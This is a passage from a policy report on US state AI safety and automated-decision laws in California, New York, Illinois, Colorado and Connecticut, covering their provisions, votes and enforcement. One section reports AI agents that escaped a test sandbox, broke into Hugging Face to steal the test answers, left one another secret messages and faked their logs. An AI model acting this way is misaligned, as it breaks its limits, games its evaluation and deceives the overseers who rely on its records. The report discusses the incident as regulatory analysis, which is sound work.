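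Newsom's objection to covering only large models can't have been decisive, because SB 53 has the same fault. It keeps the computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised this objection to SB 53, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, but he signed the bill anyway. Legislators postponed the issue. In their findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints, they concede that smaller developers may need another law in future, and the statute requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

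The bill's burden on developers changed much more than its coverage. The June 2025 report from Newsom's expert group emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener based SB 53 on that report, then reduced the bill's requirements again shortly before the final votes. According to the committee's list of late changes, legislators dropped independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

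### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was narrowed in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. An early draft also required outside evaluations, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped from the signed text. The amended act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

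Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. The main difference is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond the other two states. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but according to Latham & Watkins the audits don't begin until 2028. The later date gives auditors and developers more time to prepare for the hardest duty without delaying incident reports.

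| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; some duties in 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Required for the same kinds of incident |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
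| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the company is based. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) suggests that the laws' requirements could become a national standard in practice, even if Congress never passes one.

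### CalCompute and the whistleblowers

SB 53 protects whistleblowers and sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. Neither part regulates how developers manage catastrophic risk, and both were in the bill before Wiener added its transparency duties on July 9, 2025, in amendments he announced as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The state Senate had already passed the earlier version by 37 votes to 0. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that senators approved the bill by 29 to 8 when it returned in September with the transparency duties. The added opposition seems to have been to those duties, the law's main purpose, rather than to the two earlier parts.

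SB 53's whistleblower rules are only partly separable from its disclosure duties. They forbid a frontier developer from silencing or punishing an employee who reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The protection for reporting danger could stand alone, as it did in the original bill, but the protection for reporting violations would have no effect without the disclosure duties. Both protections serve the law's main aim, since employees may be the only people who know that a company isn't following its published framework.

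The trade groups argued that California already protects whistleblowers and shouldn't write special rules for one industry. But the general law mostly protects people who report something illegal, and Newsom's expert group pointed out that a company can create a serious risk without breaking any law. A better criticism is that the new rules protect too few people. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors in the late amendments, so an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw has no protection under SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that these changes weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

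CalCompute is separable from the safety duties. It takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, while the safety duties apply regardless. New York passed much the same duties without including a computing cluster in the law. It had created its own public computing consortium, Empire AI, through the state budget.

The cluster is also less closely connected to preventing catastrophes. According to the committee's analysis, it would support safety testing as well as other research, and universities can't afford enough computing power to study AI on the scale of the large developers. The cluster could therefore help outsiders check companies' claims about their models. But under the statute, CalCompute is also meant to enable "equitable innovation," and labor organizations get three of the consortium's 14 seats. The consortium must recommend "equitable pathways" for the state's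 technology workers and ways to use current public employees. These goals are much like those Klein disliked in the chip subsidies.

CalCompute and the whistleblower protections don't appear to have slowed SB 53. CalCompute imposes no duties on developers, and its consortium must dissolve once it delivers its report, which is due by January 1, 2027. CalCompute may have won the bill some support, since the University of California, the likely home of the cluster, and the state's labor federation both registered in favor, although each could have had other reasons. SB 1047 also contained CalCompute and whistleblower protections, so neither can explain why Newsom vetoed that bill and signed SB 53.

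### The first year of SB 53

Only California's law is in force so far. Its framework requirement is the easiest to check, because companies have to publish their frameworks, and the main developers were already doing so voluntarily. Brookings calls the law an attempt to turn those voluntary commitments into public ones that the state can enforce.

It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. In February 2026, Intelligibberish's blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* argued that OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk under its own framework and then maintained that the matching safeguards didn't apply. OpenAI read its framework differently. Because each company writes its own framework, such a dispute depends on what the company meant by its words. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a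 hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The public has no official count of incidents. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports through an online portal, but the law exempts them from public-records requests, and the office's first anonymized summary isn't due until January 2027.

The best-known incident of the year did not trigger the law's reporting requirement. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills. The agents, which were supposed to have no internet access, used an unknown software flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing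 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law might not apply. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe, and this attack caused none. The fourth, deception, has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably acted outside the test OpenAI designed, but found it unclear whether they had deceived the company. They thought the hardest condition to prove was that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. In late August the research organization METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception easier to prove, but the state would still have to show the higher risk.

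New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so their laws could miss a similar attack. A spokesperson for the California office defended the high threshold, saying SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. An agency could receive more reports than it can use, but a report under SB 53 needs little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena argue that because these reports take so little effort to write, they can be required for many more events. They would keep the high threshold for more demanding disclosures.

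The gap matters because the law's main use is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by giving the state evidence for later laws. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence came from the companies' own disclosures and from outside investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

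Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was defending his own bill during a campaign for Congress, but SB 1047 did require audits and a means of shutting models down. We can't know whether an auditor would have noticed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, responded to the incident by asking California to strengthen SB 53 with amendments that "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

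Enforcement has started, though not clearly under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. In November he sued the company, alleging in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also accused OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim, which California could bring even without a frontier-safety law.

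Newsom has moved back toward SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as a revival of parts of the bill. The agencies' recommendations followed on November 18. According to his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and widen incident reporting. The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

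All of these proposals would make the law more demanding without giving it a new purpose. California is also adding to the law through separate bills. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations to assess the safety and risks of AI models and systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Legislators had left audits out of SB 53 but returned to the subject a year later.

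SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face incident because legislators had set a high threshold for reports. CalCompute played no part in that failure, so the everything-bagel complaint doesn't explain it. A law with one main aim can fail at that aim because it requires too little.

### Narrow, or merely light?

The best-developed case for narrowness is Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation, which favors free markets, called SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. It liked that the law relies on disclosure and incident reports, leaving companies free to experiment while the state learns what the real risks are. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

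The Reason Foundation calls the law "narrow" mostly because it doesn't impose technical requirements or make companies get approval before releasing a model, which in this report's terms is an argument about weight. But the foundation worried that the quarterly summaries could become a formality that buries useful information. It also noted that training methods often become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, in four years a company could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the law wouldn't cover the new model.

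CSIS gives the rival explanation. It compared six state bills and found that the heaviest approaches had failed, while more modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, had become law. The Carnegie Endowment noted this shift in 2025, when several states responded to the fight over SB 1047 by writing bills with more transparency and less liability. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

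The two California bills suggest that the weight of a bill's duties explains its fate better than the number of its purposes does. Both bills had the same main aim, computing threshold and two additions, and both passed the legislature. Newsom vetoed the first, which had heavier duties, and signed the second, which had lighter ones. By then he also had an expert report to rely on, and a leading developer fully supported the bill. But the number of purposes had not changed, so it can't account for the different outcome. New York supports the same conclusion, because Hochul also insisted on lighter duties and left the main aim alone.

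Illinois's law requires more than the other two, yet it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to NBC News figures cited by the blog anintent. A bill can therefore require more than SB 53 and still pass. Illinois legislators had two working templates to copy, and developers were already preparing to follow them. The votes also came in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that the episode made even the Trump administration, which generally opposes AI regulation, more concerned about frontier safety. An audit requirement may have been easier to pass then than a year earlier.

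A single purpose may still have helped these bills, but the comparison can't show this because every bill in it has the same main aim. The lists of supporters and opponents of SB 53 offer some further evidence. The trade groups' objections, as the committee reproduced them, concern which developers the bill covered, trade secrets, the whistleblower rules, deadlines and fines. None of them concerns CalCompute, the one part of the bill that had little to do with safety duties. Several groups that work mainly on other problems supported SB 53, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Children's Advocacy Institute, even though it has no provisions on children. California legislators dealt with children's use of companion chatbots in a separate bill that same year.

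## Colorado's law on automated decisions, from passage to replacement

Like SB 53, Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions had one main aim, but it covered far more companies. It was meant to keep software from discriminating, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) calls the law the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act". The law never took effect: the legislature postponed it, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a lighter law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

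### A rejected tenant under the 2024 law

Suppose a property company with 200 employees rents out apartments in Denver. It buys a program that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 using credit records and court filings, and the company rejects anyone who scores below 60. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have classified this program as a "high-risk" system because its score is a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The bill defined consequential decisions as those that significantly affect a person's access to, or the cost of, housing, work, education, credit, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

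The software firm, as the developer, would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It would also have had to give the landlord documents explaining what the program was for, what kinds of data it was trained on, how the firm had tested it for discrimination and where it was likely to go wrong. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that complied with the listed duties could claim a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the state would have had to prove otherwise.

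The landlord, as the deployer, also owed reasonable care. It needed a written program for managing the risk of discrimination, which the state would judge against recognized standards such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework. It also had to complete an impact assessment of the scoring tool, covering the tool's purpose, data, known limitations, and risk of discrimination, and the landlord's steps to reduce that risk. The landlord would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the tool.

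Landlords can't see how a program was trained, so they would have needed the developer's documents to write their assessments. If the documents had come late, the assessments would have been late too. Dependent steps like these also slow building projects.

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment. Before deciding, the landlord would have had to tell her that it used the program. If she scored 52 and the landlord turned her down, it would have had to give her the main reasons, explain how much the score contributed, and disclose the type and source of the data behind the score. She might have learned that the program had counted an eviction case filed against another woman with the same name. She could then have corrected the record and appealed, and a person would have had to review the decision if that was technically feasible.

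The landlord also had to check each year that the tool was not discriminating. If it found discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law. A landlord with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if it met certain conditions, such as not training the tool on its own data, but it still had to give notice and hear appeals.

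The law also required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, unless it was obvious. This rule had little to do with discrimination and could have been a separate law, but it seems to have played almost no part in the fight that followed.

### Two years of second thoughts

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but told legislators in a letter that he had reservations. In the letter, which Epstein Becker Green quotes, he said Colorado was among the first states to attempt to regulate the industry on such a scale. He worried about complicated duties for every company that built or used these systems, and preferred a national approach. He also objected that the law regulated results regardless of intent, while most discrimination laws focus on intentional conduct. He asked the legislature to reconsider the law before it was due to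 take effect on February 1, 2026.

That June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. Rodriguez's first rewrite failed in May 2025. Negotiators reached a tentative deal during a special session in August, but it collapsed in a dispute over how developers and deployers should share liability. Legislators could agree only on a delay, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. They moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026, and left the rest largely intact, Werner (2024) noted in an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*.

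In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's law by name and, as Barnes & Thornburg notes, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. xAI sued Colorado over the law on April 9, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes its complaint that the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems." xAI also argued that key terms were too vague and that the law burdened companies outside Colorado. The law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and xAI said this exemption wrote discrimination into law.

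The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, in what National Law Review describes as the first federal attempt under the executive order to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that a company can't prevent unequal results without paying attention to race and sex. For example, a landlord whose tool rejected more applicants from one group would feel pressure to adjust the scores by group, which the department also considered discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported that the department based its claim on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause.

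Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, a week later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on May 14, thirteen days after its introduction. Its main ideas had already appeared in a framework that a state policy work group proposed to replace the 2024 law. Mondaq shows that features of the group's plan reappear in the statute, such as letting lenders combine the new notice with the ones that federal credit law requires.

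### What went and what stayed

The new law drops the term "high-risk". It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It also omits the mandatory risk programs, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, which Davis Polk lists among the most controversial parts of the old law.

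| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Yes, including tests for discrimination | Yes, but shorter |
| Deployer's risk program | Yes | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | Removed |
| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
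| Notice that the company uses the tool | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavorable decision | Yes, with the main reasons | Within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The woman who scored 52 keeps much of her protection under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The landlord can give notice through a sign in its leasing office or a link beside the online application. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the program's role in plain language and explain her rights. She can correct the mistaken eviction record, but not the score. She can then ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision who doesn't simply defer to the program. But the landlord can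 refuse if a review wouldn't be commercially reasonable, and after 30 days it might have rented the apartment to someone else.

The replacement law changed who is covered as well as how much the law requires. It dropped the exemption for small deployers, so a landlord with ten employees has the same duties as one with 200, but it gave several industries special terms. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms automatically comply when they sell insurance, and most health-care companies are exempt except when they act as employers. Schools can use the notice and appeal procedures they already have under federal student-records law. Holland & Knight (2026) found that such accommodations were missing or underdeveloped in the 2024 law.

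The new law is firmer on liability. It states that a developer can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when a deployer uses its tool as intended, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a software firm can't use its contract to pass its share of the cost to a landlord.

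### Rules, and a lawsuit waiting for them

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

The department is writing rules for two laws at once. On May 29, Polis signed the Chatbot Safety Act, a separate bill meant largely to protect children and people at risk of suicide. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says that the chatbot law doesn't require rules, but that the department thought they would make the duties clearer. The department published a combined draft on August 11, so the two subjects were joined in rulemaking even though they had passed as separate bills. It planned to circulate a revision by September 23, but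 the interim draft it took to the October 26 hearing is dated October 6. The chatbot rules may have had nothing to do with the timing, since the automated-decision rules were complicated enough by themselves.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* found that the August draft went well beyond the statute. For instance, the draft would require companies to give the main reasons for a rejection, a requirement the legislature had left out of the 2026 law. The draft would bar the human reviewer from using automated decision-making technology to help with the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

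The law applies only to tools that "materially influence" a decision, and the hardest question is when a tool does so. The interim draft presumes influence if the output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision matches it. Suppose the landlord's manager sees the score of 52, calls the applicant's last landlord, learns that she stopped paying rent, and turns her down. The rule would presume that the score influenced the manager, but the landlord could rebut this by showing that the manager reviewed the evidence independently. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalizes a tool for being accurate.

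Without some presumption, though, a company could have an employee glance at every score and claim that the tool played no real part. New York City's experience suggests that this matters. Since 2023 the city has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, but employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders had no way to tell.

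At the October hearing, business groups also complained that they had too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for twelve months after the final rules, or at least staggered dates, because the office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. But EPIC, a privacy group, said at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

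Enforcement will probably begin later than January 1. On April 27, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado had approved an agreement between xAI, the Justice Department and the state that pauses enforcement. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) applies to the 2024 law and to any replacement passed in the same legislative session, so it covers SB 26-189. Once the state adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to request a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general can't pursue violations that occur before the judge rules on that request or in the 14 days afterward. If the state adopted its rules on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28 to file, and the ruling might come months later. Companies would have legal duties in the meantime, but the state could never penalize breaches from that period.

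The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the docket as of mid-November, shows no request for an injunction and no ruling on any constitutional claim. The courts have therefore never decided whether the 2024 law was constitutional. xAI may have to rewrite much of its complaint, because the duty of care it challenged no longer exists.

### Why the first law failed

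Critics of SB 24-205 objected to how much it required, whom it covered and how it defined discrimination. The bill had hardly any extra purposes, so the everything-bagel complaint doesn't explain its failure.

The original law's vague wording was a problem because a landlord couldn't easily know in advance what reasonable care required, or when a score became a substantial factor. But legislators could have fixed the definitions without repealing the duties that depended on them, and they had two years to do it. The replacement passed almost unanimously even though it also relies on vague terms, including "commercially reasonable" and an output that is a "non-de minimis factor" in a decision.

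Industry opposition fits the evidence better, since the legislature removed the duties that companies had found most burdensome. The law's broad coverage probably increased that opposition. Banks, hospitals, insurers, schools and landlords each had their own reasons to object, and most received special terms in the new law. Covering more industries can therefore endanger a bill in the same way as adding more purposes, a risk that SB 53 mostly avoided by covering so few companies.

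Federal pressure came too late to be the original cause of the law's replacement. Legislators had tried and failed to rewrite the law twice before Trump signed the executive order, and Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the law. The lawsuit may still have persuaded legislators to finish, and to remove the duty of care instead of softening it. The federal objection was also to the law's purpose, and limiting a law to one purpose does not protect it from powerful opponents who reject that purpose. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 administration proposal still singled out the ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after its repeal.

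These explanations overlap, and one state's experience can't fully separate them. Companies opposed the law partly because it was demanding and partly because they couldn't tell what it required. But Colorado's experience does show that a law with one main purpose can still be unpopular enough to be replaced before it takes effect.

### Similar bills in other states

Virginia's legislature passed a bill much like Colorado's in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24. He wrote that the bill's rigid framework would discourage investment and most burden small firms without legal departments. He also thought existing laws on discrimination and privacy already protected consumers. Like Polis, he objected mainly to how burdensome the rules were and how widely they applied.

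In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has tried for years to pass a law on automated decisions. In 2024 a Senate committee narrowed her bill, AB 2930, to employment, and she withdrew it. Her next bill, AB 1018, would have required developers to test their tools for discriminatory effects and deployers to notify people and let them seek corrections and appeal. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, but she postponed it in September, before a final Senate vote, after heavy opposition from business and health-care groups.

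California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions under an existing privacy law, and they take effect on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two sets. California's rules apply only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when a tool makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. Colorado's have no size threshold and apply even when a tool merely helps a person decide. But where California's rules apply, they are stricter, because a business generally must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to someone who can overturn it.

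Texas reached a different compromise. The first draft of its AI act resembled Colorado's law, but the version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 forbids discrimination only when it is intentional, and specifies that unequal results alone don't prove intent. The act also bans AI systems meant to encourage self-harm or to produce sexual images of children, bars government agencies from scoring citizens' social behavior, and lets companies test products under relaxed rules. It has more purposes than SB 24-205 but places much lighter duties on private companies. It took effect on schedule, while Colorado's law never took effect.

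MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 33 bills on Colorado's model in 2025 and about a dozen on frontier safety. Two of the frontier bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became law, while none of the 33 seems to have done so in its original form. If two of the roughly 45 bills had passed at random, the probability that both would be frontier bills would be (12/45) × (11/44), or 1 in 15. This suggests that the type of bill mattered, but the calculation treats the bills as independent, and states copied from one another. New York also amended the RAISE Act to match SB 53.

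The comparison is also little help in judging the effect of having several purposes, since both kinds of bill usually have one main aim. Legislators had not lost interest in discrimination, since they introduced nearly three times as many Colorado-style bills on it as bills on catastrophic risk. But they had much more trouble passing the Colorado-style bills.

### What civil-rights groups say the change gave up

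Civil-rights groups want automated-decision laws to find discrimination before it harms many people. A 2023 model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law would require companies to evaluate their tools before using them and assess the effects every year afterward. EPIC has also long argued for mandatory impact assessments. By that standard, Colorado gave up the central part of its law and kept the parts that help individuals challenge a decision after a company makes it.

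The difference matters because discrimination is often impossible to see in a single case. Suppose the landlord's program approves 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold that federal guidelines have used since 1978 as a warning sign in hiring. Every rejected applicant might still receive an accurate explanation, such as a short credit history, and have no wrong data to correct. Each could use every right in the 2026 law without learning that the program rejects Black applicants twice as often. A good impact assessment under the 2024 law would have compared the two groups and examined whether credit history predicts unpaid rent well enough to justify the gap.

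Youngkin answered that discrimination is already illegal. Existing law can indeed apply to these tools. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a housing voucher, was turned down for an apartment because a company called SafeRent gave her a low score. The building's managers told her that they didn't accept appeals. She and others sued under fair-housing and consumer laws, and in 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years.

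But Louis knew that a score had decided her application, and many applicants never find out. The notice in Colorado's new law would help them find out, but it would not give them the figures for other applicants that they usually need to show that a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. Lawyers can demand such data once a lawsuit is under way, but someone must first suspect a pattern and either pay for the case or find a lawyer who will take the risk.

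Federal agencies once did some of that work, but in April 2025 Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. Intent can seldom be proved when software is involved, so the order reduced federal enforcement in the kind of case that scoring tools are most likely to cause. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases under several federal laws.

Existing law also doesn't settle whether the developer is liable. Derek Mobley, who says more than 100 employers rejected him through software made by Workday, sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. Colorado's new law is clearer on this point than federal law because it expressly makes developers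 liable for their share of the fault. But a plaintiff still has to detect the discrimination, and the state no longer requires the companies that hold the data to look for it.

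## Two laws that bundle many AI duties: Connecticut and the European Union

Thirteen days after Colorado replaced its law, Connecticut enacted one that covers subjects from chatbots to layoffs. Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026, according to the official bill history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Some law firms give the date as May 29 or June 2, and Lamont's office did not announce the signing until June 2. The 74-page act is also called the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, or CART Act. In most states its contents would probably have been six separate bills, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is another large bundle. Both laws passed, although critics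 of everything-bagel lawmaking predict trouble for laws like these.

### What Connecticut put in one act

The act gives most of its parts their own start dates:

| Part | Main duty | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Detect signs of suicide risk, refer users to help and never claim to be human; extra limits for minors | January 1, 2027 |
| Employment decisions | Notify applicants and workers before software helps decide about them | October 1, 2027 |
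| Frontier whistleblowers | No retaliation; large developers also need an anonymous reporting channel | October 1, 2026; channel by January 1, 2027 |
| Synthetic content | Embed data about its origin in AI-made images, audio and video | October 1, 2026 |
| Minors on social media | Age checks, parental consent for personalized feeds, a default limit of one hour a day | January 1, 2028 |
| Layoff notices | State whether a mass layoff is related to AI or other new technology | October 1, 2026 |
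| AI subscriptions | Disclose limits on use before charging a customer | October 1, 2026 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Officials plan a program for testing products under relaxed rules | July 1, 2027; recommendations by January 1, 2028 |
| Independent verification organizations | A state pilot with up to five of them | July 1, 2027 |
| Training | An online AI academy at a state college | By December 31, 2026 |

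The act defines an AI companion as a chatbot that responds like a human and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a user clearly expresses a risk of suicide, the chatbot must refer them to help such as the 988 lifeline. If the user does so again, the next referral must follow clinical best practice. For users under 18, the company must also prevent the chatbot from flirting, praising them excessively or acting lonely when they try to leave.

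The employment rules are simpler. Suppose a Hartford hospital uses a program to rank applicants for a nursing job in November 2027. Before deciding, the hospital must tell each applicant in writing that it uses the program, what the program is called, which kinds of personal data it analyzes, where the data came from and how they will affect the decision. Unlike the landlord under Colorado's new law, the hospital doesn't have to explain why it rejected an applicant.

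Almost all of these parts are separable, and some of the smaller provisions resemble the conditions that Klein disliked in the chip subsidies. The Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the AI academy. Home visitors must mention it to the parents of infants, and the Treasurer must try to reach parents whose children have a state "baby bond", a trust for children born into poorer families. The *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) from Connecticut's Office of Fiscal Analysis estimates that the Labor Department's notice will cost $1,000 and the Treasurer's will cost nothing. These notices make the act longer, but no other duty in it has to wait for them.

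### How the bill passed after two failures

Senator James Maroney, the bill's main author, had already tried twice to pass an AI bill. His 2024 bill, on which Colorado based its law, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It passed the Senate but died in the House after Lamont threatened a veto. His 2025 bill, SB 2, still required risk assessments for high-risk AI and also died after passing the Senate. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) attributes that failure to another veto threat from Lamont, who worried that the bill could hamper innovation.

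Lamont opposed the 2025 bill but signed SB 5, and the earlier bill's duties on high-risk AI explain this better than its number of purposes. The 2025 bill was already an omnibus that covered subjects such as election deepfakes. SB 5 has no general rules on high-risk AI, and its rules on private companies' automated decisions apply only to employment. Newsom's two decisions in California followed a similar pattern.

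Bundling did hurt the less controversial parts of SB 2 in 2025, because they failed with the rest of the bill. Legislators saved one of them, a ban on spreading AI-made intimate images of people without their consent, by passing it in that year's budget act.

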